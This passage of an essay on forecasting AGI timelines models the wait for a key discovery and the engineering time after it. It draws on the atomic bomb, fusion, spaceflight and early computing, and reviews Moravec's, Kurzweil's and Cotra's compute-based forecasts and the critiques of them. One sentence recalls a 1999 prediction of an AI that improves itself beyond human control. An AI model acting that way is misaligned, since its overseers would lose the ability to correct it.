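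Mokyr could reply that these measurements widened the base, because they count as knowledge of nature under his definition. But if every successful improvement counts as evidence of a wider base, no case could contradict him. His thesis is easier to test as the claim that improvement is slower and more wasteful without an explanation, and the history of steam engines supports that claim. Engineers took more than a century to find gains that they would have known to look for with Carnot's formula.

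Rahimi and Recht describe something similar in machine learning. Researchers adjust a network's design until gradient descent, the usual training method, works on it. A better training method can then give worse results on new data, because the design was chosen to suit gradient descent. If nobody knows why the parts work together, improving one can make the whole system worse.

Mokyr's thesis concerns continued improvement, so its importance for AGI depends on how much more improvement AGI requires. A field one or two steps away could finish before its lack of understanding slows it down, but one that needs decades of further gains might not. Mokyr also observes that in the last two centuries science has often caught up with an invention, sometimes because of the invention itself, as when the steam engine led Carnot to try to explain how it worked. AI could likewise lead to the knowledge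 needed to explain it while researchers continue to build.

### Gold and flapping wings

Tinkering also produced long failures. Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to make gold by chemical means, and Mokyr notes that Isaac Newton was among them. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes alchemy as a useful and perhaps necessary precursor of chemistry, but alchemists never made gold. Their method could not work because chemical reactions rearrange an atom's electrons, while its nucleus determines which element it is. Turning another element into gold requires changing the nucleus, as physicists at Harvard did in 1941 when they used fast neutrons to turn mercury into radioactive gold.

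Suppose a method can work, and each experiment independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* experiments is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 10 percent after 100 experiments and 63 percent after 1,000. If the method cannot work, the chance stays at zero. An experimenter who begins 50 percent sure that the method can work should still be 27 percent sure after 1,000 failures. Trial and error is therefore a slow way to learn that a method is hopeless, which would have been clear at once from a theory of the nucleus.

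Flapping-wing aircraft were a different kind of failure, because the method works for birds. Their example showed people that flight was possible but led many to copy the wrong part of it, the flapping. For centuries, inventors tried to fly by flapping wings with their own muscles, which Kokotajlo estimates provide about a tenth as much power for their weight as a bird's. In 1799, the English engineer George Cayley proposed a better approach, with a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust. A human-powered aircraft with flapping wings finally flew for about 20 seconds in 2010, with the help of modern materials.

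| Attempt | Could builders see partial success? | Could the method reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Yes, in water pumped for each load of coal | Yes |
| Aeroplane | Yes, in measured lift and longer glides | Yes |
| Aspirin | Yes, in patients' fevers and pain | Yes |
| Gold by chemistry | Rarely, and gold-coloured metals misled them | No |
| Flapping by muscle | Hardly, since most attempts ended in a fall | Only with modern materials |

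The successful builders could tell when a change had helped, and their methods could reach the goal. AI researchers can see improvement on many tasks, although critics dispute whether the tests measure general intelligence. Researchers have no theory that predicts whether their present methods can reach AGI.

Mokyr adds that some techniques cannot be invented until people understand something about why they work. His examples are medical scanners based on nuclear resonance and software for computer-aided design. The atomic bomb also belongs in this group, since nobody would have separated kilograms of uranium-235 without a theoretical reason to. Researchers will have to understand intelligence before they can build AGI if it is like the bomb in this respect, but not if it is like aspirin. In the second case, they may still have to try a great many things, and the history of other inventions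 cannot be used to predict how many.

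## What knowing the mechanism does to a forecast

The bomb comparison conflates how long researchers will wait for a missing discovery with how long the engineering will take after that. A simple model separates the two by writing the arrival time as *T* = *D* + *E*, where *D* is the wait for the discovery and *E* is the engineering time.

The discovery can be a method that no theory explains. The Wrights had no theory that predicted lift, but by 1902 they had a method that could get them into the air. For AGI, the discovery is any method that could reach it with only engineering left to do.

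### A wait in two stages

Suppose nobody has made the discovery yet. Its hazard rate, λ (lambda), is the chance per year that somebody makes it, given that nobody has so far. If λ stays constant, the chance of waiting longer than *x* years is exp(−λ*x*). With a fixed *E*, AGI arrives within *t* years only if the discovery comes in the first *t* − *E* years:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − exp(−λ(*t* − *E*)), for *t* greater than *E*

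If λ is 1/30 a year, the average wait for the discovery is 30 years. With *E* = 7 years, roughly the time from the discovery of fission to the first bomb test, AGI would arrive within ten years only if researchers made the discovery in the first three. The chance of that is 1 − exp(−3/30), or about 10 percent. The median arrival is almost 28 years away.

Let *q* be the chance that somebody has already made the discovery. If somebody has, *D* is zero and AGI arrives in seven years, so the overall chance of AGI within ten years becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × 10 percent. At *q* = 0.5, that chance is about 55 percent, and the median time to AGI falls from 28 years to seven.

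| Chance that the discovery has been made (*q*) | λ = 1/60 | λ = 1/30 | λ = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 91% | 92% |

Quadrupling λ adds at most 13 percentage points to the ten-year figure, while raising *q* from 0 to 0.5 adds more than 40. People can estimate λ by counting how often past technologies arrived, but *q* is specific to AI, and nuclear history contains no evidence on it. Two forecasters could agree on every date from 1932 to 1945 and still give ten-year figures of 19 and 91 percent if one puts *q* at 0.1 and the other at 0.9.

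The choice of *q* matters less over longer periods. In the model, the probability of AGI within 50 years is 76 percent at *q* = 0 and 88 percent at *q* = 0.5. A critic who is sure that something essential is missing should still expect AGI within 50 years, unless they also think that λ is well below 1/30 or that the engineering will take decades.

### Fusion power and the Moon

All of these figures assume that seven years of engineering is enough. Controlled fusion shows that a known mechanism does not guarantee a short *E*, although people who say the bomb came quickly because physicists understood fission come close to assuming that it does.

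Fusion joins light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which constantly loses energy as radiation. In 1955 the British scientist John Lawson calculated what a useful reactor would require. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains his reasoning. The heat a plasma gets from its own reactions rises with the square of its density, because each reaction needs two nuclei to meet. The energy it radiates rises at the same rate, so density cancels out, and the plasma can keep itself hot only above a certain temperature, about 50 million degrees Celsius for this fuel. Lawson also showed that the energy gain of a pulse, the energy released divided by the energy supplied, depends on the temperature and on the density multiplied by the length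 of the pulse.

Physicists in 1955 had the principle of a fusion reactor and a good idea of the quantities. They were better placed than Frisch and Peierls had been in 1940. But Lawson's analysis did not show how to hold the plasma in place. Wurzel and Hsu describe how the work of producing, heating and controlling stable plasmas gave rise to the discipline of plasma physics.

The first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than it received took place on 5 December 2022, 67 years after Lawson's analysis, at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California. Its gain was 1.5. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that the facility reached a gain of 4.13 in April 2025. In tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that hold plasma with magnets, the highest gain still dates from 1997.

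Lawson had put the gain of a useful reactor at 2, but a practical power plant will probably need about 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers. If a laser turns 10 percent of its electricity into light, it uses ten units of electricity to deliver one unit of energy to the fuel. If the plant turns 40 percent of the fusion heat back into electricity, it gets back less than two units at a gain of 4.13 and 40 units at a gain of 100, which leaves 30 for the grid after powering the laser.

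Specialists who agree on the mechanism of fusion still disagree about when it will supply electricity. The American company Helion Energy says it will supply Microsoft by 2028 (TechSpot, *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*, 2026). Its competitor Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to connect a plant to the grid in the early 2030s (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura*, 2026). Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international ITER project, says that no fusion plant will join the grid in the next five to ten years (Antena 3, *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, relaying a Financial Times report). ITER's own tokamak, under construction since 2007, is due to start producing fusion energy in 2039 (WKMS, *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation's first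 license*, 2026). The companies are raising money, which gives them a reason to promise early dates, but the disagreement would be wide even without Helion.

Fusion weapons took much less time. The United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952, three years before Lawson's analysis, by using a fission bomb to compress and heat the fuel. Nobody had to hold the plasma steady or sell the energy at a competitive price. *E* therefore depends on the device people want as well as on the mechanism.

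Spaceflight also had a long engineering stage. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, which gives a rocket's gain in speed, in 1903. The first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926, and the first people landed on the Moon in 1969. Most of that time passed before anyone paid for a Moon landing. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a study for the US Congress.

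| Result | Counting from | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test, 1945 | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Moon landing, 1969 | Rocket equation, 1903 | 66 years |
| Moon landing, 1969 | Funding for Apollo, 1961 | 8 years |
| Fusion gain above 1, 2022 | Lawson's analysis, 1955 | 67 years |
| Fusion power plant, none by October 2026 | Lawson's analysis, 1955 | Over 70 years |

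These cases are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give a typical value of *E*, but they refute the claim that *E* must be short once people know the mechanism. *E* can be long, perhaps because work that looks like engineering from the outside can require further discoveries, each of which takes time. After the plutonium gun failed in 1944, Los Alamos had to make one such discovery, which took about a year. Fusion researchers have faced a series of such problems for seven decades.

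To allow for this in the model, let *r* be the chance that the engineering takes seven years, and suppose that otherwise it takes more than ten. The chance of AGI within ten years is then *r* times the earlier figure.

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| *q* = 0.5 | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| *q* = 1 | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Someone who is certain that AI researchers already have the right method, but thinks the remaining engineering will probably be slow, as it has been for fusion, should give AGI a 20 percent chance within ten years. Someone who puts the probability that they have the method, *q*, at only 0.25, but is sure that the engineering time, *E*, will be short, should give it 32 percent. How much *q* affects the forecast therefore depends on how likely the engineering is to be quick.

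Uncertainty about *E* also makes it harder to test whether the method is correct. If the engineering takes exactly seven years, a decade without AGI proves that nobody had the discovery at the start. If *q*, the chance that somebody had it at the start, and *r* are both 0.5, a decade without AGI lowers *q* only to about 34 percent. A long delay is compatible with a correct method, as in fusion, where researchers have been right about the principle throughout.

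### What money can shorten

Governments can pay for engineering work, but they cannot produce a discovery on demand. Levin and Maas explain the difference by a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. A problem with a small surface area may need a sequence of theoretical ideas from a few exceptional people, so extra staff will not help much. They therefore doubt that even a vast budget in 1932 would have produced a bomb by 1935, whereas by 1942 the roadmap had made the surface area much larger.

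Whether sub-problems can be solved in parallel can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a project has three sub-problems left, and each takes an average of ten years to solve, with a constant hazard rate. If each solution depends on the one before, the chance of finishing all three within ten years is about 8 percent. If three teams can work on them at the same time, the chance is about 25 percent, even with no improvement in anyone's ability.

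Suppose a crash programme cuts *E* from 12 years to 3.5, the length Levin and Maas give for the Manhattan Project. If the discovery has been made, the programme cuts the wait by 71 percent. If the discovery has not been made and takes another 30 years on average, the expected wait falls from 42 years to 33.5, or by 20 percent.

Money can sometimes shorten *D* too. Had Szilard raised the £2,000 he wanted for testing every element, somebody might have noticed fission years earlier. But Levin and Maas's claim is about enormous budgets in cases with no such list of candidates to test, and they point out that doubling the number of researchers does not reliably double the number of theoretical advances.

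Their paper describes three ways that AGI research might go, each of which corresponds to different values in the model:

- **A runway later.** More basic research has to come first, after which a crash programme could finish the job. Here *q* is low, and money will shorten *E* once the discovery arrives. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely in 2020.
- **A runway already.** Researchers have the method, perhaps without realising it, and mostly need to scale it up. Here *q* is 1, and the date depends heavily on who recognises the opportunity and pays for it.
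- **No runway.** One last theoretical idea suddenly makes AGI possible with computers and software that already exist. Here *E* is close to zero, and a crash programme has nothing to speed up.

With no runway, meaning that no engineering has to follow the discovery, the chance of AGI within ten years is 28 percent, compared with 10 percent in the basic model for the same λ. Levin and Maas would be surprised if AGI needed no such engineering, since the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed it on a large scale. But they chose these precedents because they were megaprojects, which would have excluded any technology completed by one inexpensive idea.

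### How to recognise a runway

Levin and Maas propose six signals that a field is approaching a runway. Fusion is a useful check on them because its mechanism is known and it has still taken a long time. The table compares fusion with the bomb project at the end of 1942, though some of the fusion entries are debatable.

| Signal | Atomic bomb, end of 1942 | Fusion power, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems that add up to the device | Yes | Largely, including confinement, materials and fuel |
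| A production function linking inputs to progress | Rough, since the critical mass was uncertain | Partial, since physicists can estimate gain better than cost |
| Progress that depends on equipment more than on new ideas | Yes, mainly factories | Largely, including lasers and magnets |
| Several approaches that teams can try in parallel | Yes, uranium and plutonium | Yes, including tokamaks and lasers |
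| Quick feedback from tests | Quick for measurements, slow for the bomb itself | Slow for the largest machines |
| Well-informed actors who spend heavily or change their policies | Yes, a secret military project | Heavy private investment, but no crash programme |

Fusion shows most of the signals. *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts private investment at over $13 billion, although no company has yet shown that it can generate energy on a commercial scale. So a field can look ready for large-scale funding and still be many years from its goal. The signals are better evidence that money would help than of how soon the work would finish. Levin and Maas admit that their criteria are vague, and say that if the criteria were fully concrete, everyone would already know how close the runway was. Applying the criteria to AI today requires newer evidence than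 Levin and Maas had.

Fusion has never had a crash programme. Levin and Maas put ITER's projected cost at just under $2 billion a year, shared among several countries, compared with $80 billion a year for a project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo. More money might have produced a fusion power plant by now, but each large machine would still have taken years to build and test.

Spending is also most effective when it has a clear goal. Levin and Maas take their figure for peak spending on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, 0.4 percent of GDP, from Stine, who compares both programmes with US government research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion. Energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, yet people generally regard its early programmes as less successful. Annual spending on it never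 rose above 0.1 percent of GDP, and it had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap energy and a cleaner environment. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each had one goal, and the government was the only customer. AGI is more like energy research in these respects, because its developers disagree about what would count as success and most of them have to sell what they build.

Even with a roadmap, planners can misjudge *E* and its cost. According to Stine, the original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project had spent $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, about fifteen times as much.

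DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began too early and failed, but its failure does not show what a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have achieved. The initiative cost about $100 million a year, which was less than 0.003 percent of US GDP in 1983 and less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

Levin and Maas still take the possibility of a successful sprint seriously. Even if nine out of ten government sprints are premature, the tenth could produce AGI. A government might also start before it is sure that a runway exists because it fears that a rival will start first. This links *E* to *q* in the model, since powerful people who believe that the discovery has been made have a reason to pay for a shorter *E*. A forecaster who raises *q* should therefore often raise *r* as well.

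### Physical quantities instead of precedents

Some replies to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) argued that forecasters should ignore the history of technology altogether and reason from physics. Korzekwa lists patterns he noticed while studying past inventions for the research group AI Impacts. He found, for example, that the first version of a technology is usually almost useless and that rapid improvement follows. He had not rigorously checked how widely the patterns hold, and he named the atomic bomb as the clearest exception to the one about first versions. Its builders had to make the first version work as a weapon, partly because fissile material was so scarce.

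A commenter on the forum copy of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that anyone can find a pattern by choosing the right measure and period. Early atomic bombs were comparable to conventional ones in explosive power per dollar, so by that measure they seem to continue a trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, however, made messages more than ten million times faster. The commenter preferred to look at physical facts, such as the masses of atoms. Early in the twentieth century, people could have used these to work out how powerful a nuclear weapon could be, which they could not have done from how fast ordinary explosives were improving.

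When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into barium-141, krypton-92 and three neutrons, the products weigh about 0.08 percent less than the original particles. By *E* = *mc*², where *E* is energy, one kilogram of uranium would release about 7 × 10¹³ joules if all of it fissioned. That is roughly 17 million times the energy from a kilogram of TNT, which releases about 4 million joules. A real bomb releases less because only part of its uranium fissions, but no trend in chemical explosives could have suggested a number close to this.

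Nobody could have predicted from these masses when the bomb would arrive. They were the same in 1913 and in 1945, and they did not show that a neutron would split uranium. The values also have to be right, since a wrong mass for helium had misled Szilard about beryllium.

Korzekwa's patterns are open to the commenter's criticism because he selected his cases and measures informally. But the commenter's method can replace them only when researchers know which quantity matters and can measure it, and when the question is about the size of an effect or a physical limit. The method can help forecast a date near the end of a project, when most of the remaining work is production at a known rate, as it was for anyone who knew both the critical mass and the output of a separation plant. It doesn't help with *D*, and it helps little with an *E* that contains undiscovered problems. For those, a forecaster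 has to use precedents or admit to guessing.

The commenter's example for computing is the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. By one estimate, 10¹⁵ calculations per second could match a human brain. If each calculation erased one bit, the minimum power would be about three millionths of a watt, while a brain uses about 20 watts. The limit therefore leaves much room for more efficient computers, but we can't derive a date for AGI from it.

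## What computing history has been used to predict

In 1837 the English mathematician Charles Babbage described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never built. The design had a "mill" to do arithmetic, a "store" to hold numbers, and punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom, to supply instructions. The machine could have repeated a series of steps and chosen what to do next based on an earlier result. These are the essentials of a general-purpose computer, but nobody had a working one until the 1940s. The wait for the discovery, *D*, ended in 1837, and the engineering time, *E*, was about a century, longer than fusion power has taken so far.

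### What Babbage lacked

Victorian workshops could probably have made parts precise enough for Babbage's Analytical Engine. In 1991, London's Science Museum finished the calculating section of his simpler Difference Engine No. 2, using his drawings and parts no more accurate than his contemporaries could make, and it worked. The Analytical Engine would have been much larger, though, and few people needed enough arithmetic to justify paying for it. The British government had spent about £17,000 on an earlier engine that Babbage did not finish, and withdrew its support in 1842.

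The machine would also have been slow. In an 1842 account of the design, the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea reported that it would take three minutes to multiply two 20-digit numbers. ENIAC, which American engineers completed in 1945, could multiply two ten-digit numbers in about three thousandths of a second. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes roughly four ten-digit multiplications, so ENIAC was more than 10,000 times faster.

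ENIAC got its speed from about 18,000 vacuum tubes, which engineers had first developed for radio, and the US Army funded it during wartime because it wanted artillery tables. Someone who understood Babbage's design perfectly in 1837 could not have foreseen either the tubes or the funding. Fusion researchers have mostly been held up by problems in their own field, but computing had to wait for a component that people in another field invented.

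### Waiting for the hardware

Slow computers may in turn have held back AI, as Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for decades. As Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he realised in the early 1970s that his mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field instead needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

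In his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the human nervous system. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

His later estimate started from the retina, whose job vision researchers understood fairly well. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons that the retina detects edges or motion at a million points, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

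1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. He estimated that this would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second by scaling up from the retina, since the brain is about 100,000 times as large. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of that speed. The scaling is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation for its size as the retina, and that programmers could reproduce it as efficiently.

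| Forecast | Computing power thought necessary | Date | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | A million times that of existing computers | About 1988 | No human-level AI |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second | About 2010, on a supercomputer | Hardware came early, human-level AI did not follow |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second | 2023, for $1,000 | Hardware late |
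| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | Several estimates of the brain's power | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Still open |

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected computing power to keep getting cheaper at an accelerating rate. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in late 2022 for about $1,600 was more than ten times too slow for his 2023 forecast, even in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. So forecasts of the supply of computing power can be wrong too. It is too early to judge Kurzweil's forecast for AGI itself. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also combined estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within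 the first third of this century.

These estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of up to 2,000, but if computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows 2,000-fold in about 16 years. A forecaster could therefore be very unsure about the brain and still narrow the date to within a decade or two. They would also have to assume that AI arrives soon after computers match the brain, which no hardware trend can establish. Moravec's 1988 forecast failed on this assumption, since the hardware he predicted arrived on time.

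In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned the assumption that progress depends on the computer a typical researcher uses. He asked whether a funder could then speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others. If this would fail, progress also depends on how many people are having ideas, and a hardware trend alone cannot predict the date.

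### Biological anchors, step by step

The most detailed forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The foundation asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called the report the most informative forecast he knew of, but he was not an independent judge, since he was then one of the foundation's leaders. Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

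Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, describes her method. She asked when an AI project could afford to train a single model that would be transformative if people ran many copies of it. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3.

Cotra began by estimating how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020. She used six "anchors", most of them based on the brain or its evolution, and gave each a weight:

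| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from feedback on short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, with tasks about 1,000 times longer | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
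| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks about 1,000 times longer again | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

For the neural-network anchors, the calculation is roughly:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example

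The last term is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹³ examples would need 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 10³² if each lasts 1,000 seconds. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She called this her largest source of uncertainty, because nobody could measure it.

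She then estimated how quickly such a model would become affordable:

1. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit.
2. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold.
3. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. She based this ceiling partly on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

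Each year, spending therefore grows by a factor of 1.41, the amount of computation a dollar buys by 1.32, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 1.32. Multiplied together, these give about 2.5. This is the yearly growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation a project can afford, adjusted for better algorithms. The wait is then:

years = log(FLOP required ÷ FLOP available now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

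Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP takes about 29 years at this rate, which gives 2049. Cotra's full model, with its limits and wide distributions, gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Forecasters can extrapolate from past records of prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms, though Cotra had little data on algorithms. No such record exists for the amount of computation AGI requires. Her anchors are guesses at that amount, and their medians differ by a factor of 10 trillion.

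### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the amount of computation a brain does can't be used to estimate how much an AI needs. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed, and he thinks that not knowing even one of the other two ruins the forecast.

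Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. He argues that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply the 20 watts that a brain uses. In a 2021 written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that the energy used by brains and by AI systems is "basically unanchored from each other", because it passes through so many different steps. He thinks computation looks more comparable only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use it. Ngo was not persuaded that learning more would always favour Yudkowsky's view. When Ngo studied how humans came to surpass chimpanzees, the details moved him away from it.

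The energy example shows that two systems can do similar work with very different amounts of a resource, but not that the brain's computation is irrelevant, since computation is much closer to what thinking consists of than electricity is. Cotra's wide range also allows for a lot of ignorance. At her growth rate, overestimating the requirement tenfold delays the predicted date by only about two and a half years.

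Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if the methods of 2020 could not produce AGI with a model of any size. The chance that they could is a version of *q*, the chance that researchers already have a workable method. Cotra in effect set it at about 90 percent, since she gave a combined weight of 90 percent to anchors that assume a large enough model would succeed. Neither brains nor nematodes provide evidence for that figure.

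*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) similarly argues that a rough estimate is useful only if every guess in it has some connection with reality. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five, which is still useful. But averaging several guesses that have no connection with reality does not help. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where most of the computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms that have little to do with how humans became intelligent.

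Cotra's defenders can keep her framework and replace the anchors. One commenter on her announcement noted that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a larger requirement and a slower rate of improvement. According to the 2026 reply, Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the computation AGI needs. The framework helps work out what a guess about the requirement implies, but it cannot be used to check whether the guess is right.

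### How the inputs fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with later data. He found that her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer, which added to growth, but her largest error was in algorithms. She expected their efficiency to rise by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it rose by about 200 percent a year, or threefold.

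Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, a newer system needed about 44 times less, which means the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimise directly for a system nobody has built. Alexander says later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

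Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, according to Epoch's figures. Alexander says Cotra expected a factor of 3.6, but her inputs multiply to about 2.5, so she was further off than he suggests. The table applies the formula above to both growth rates, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and ignoring any limits on spending or progress.

| FLOP required | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
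|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime) | 2033 | 2025 |
| 10³² (short horizon) | 2043 | 2029 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 2049 | 2031 |
| 10³⁷ (long horizon) | 2055 | 2034 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2065 | 2037 |

Correcting the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by 18 years. It also makes the choice of anchor matter less, because the range from a lifetime to all of evolution now covers 12 years instead of 32. The strongest argument for Cotra's approach is that, if a large enough model would work and growth continues, even a very poor estimate of the requirement gives a date accurate to within a decade or so. But spending cannot grow this quickly for long, so the later dates in the fast column are the most likely to be too early.

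Alexander also relies on an update to Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI systems that speed up AI research. Davidson's model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040, and *Takeoff Speeds Update*, by John Crox (2025), moved this to about 2030. Alexander attributes the new date to Epoch's numbers, but Crox found that Epoch's growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the computation required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. This cut also depends on a guess, that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to support with data.

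Alexander's conclusion that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late is premature, because there is no agreed date for AGI's arrival and he compares her forecast with current ones instead. Several of the models behind those forecasts are based on hers and use the same growth data, so their agreement with a corrected version of her report is weak evidence that either is right. Cotra did, however, move her own median to 2040 in 2022.

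The size of the correction is still a reason to be cautious about models with many inputs. Cotra gave transformative AI only an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, partly because she entered single values for important growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that she should have used distributions, which would have made the model less confident.

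The critics and Alexander also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's prediction came true. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because researchers would find new methods if the current ones were too slow. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines, but that the current methods have been fast enough without a new paradigm. The 2026 reply argues that test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation on a question before it answers, changed the relation between training and performance that Cotra relied on. Its evidence is that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with less than ten times the training computation, while earlier generations had used about 100 times more than their predecessors. A commenter answered that test-time compute quickly becomes expensive and gave only a temporary boost.

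Yudkowsky gets some credit for anticipating test-time compute. When Ngo said in 2021 that it was hard to make neural networks use more computation while running, Yudkowsky replied that people would probably invent designs that could. But test-time compute works on top of large trained models, so it is a weak example of the kind of breakthrough that would make Cotra's method irrelevant. Yudkowsky has also been wrong about a date. He acknowledges that in 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human control.

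### Early forecasts and their outcomes

Alan Turing used estimates of the brain's storage capacity to make a forecast 70 years before Cotra. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he noted that these estimates ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and guessed that 10⁹ would be enough to imitate a person in conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling a computer with that much storage from a person after five minutes of conversation.

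A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about as much memory as an ordinary home computer had in 2000, but no program of that time could hold the kind of conversation Turing described. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, reported that questioners mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a character. Turing had predicted the hardware correctly, but the conversation came about 25 years later than he expected, from a model that needed far more than 125 megabytes.

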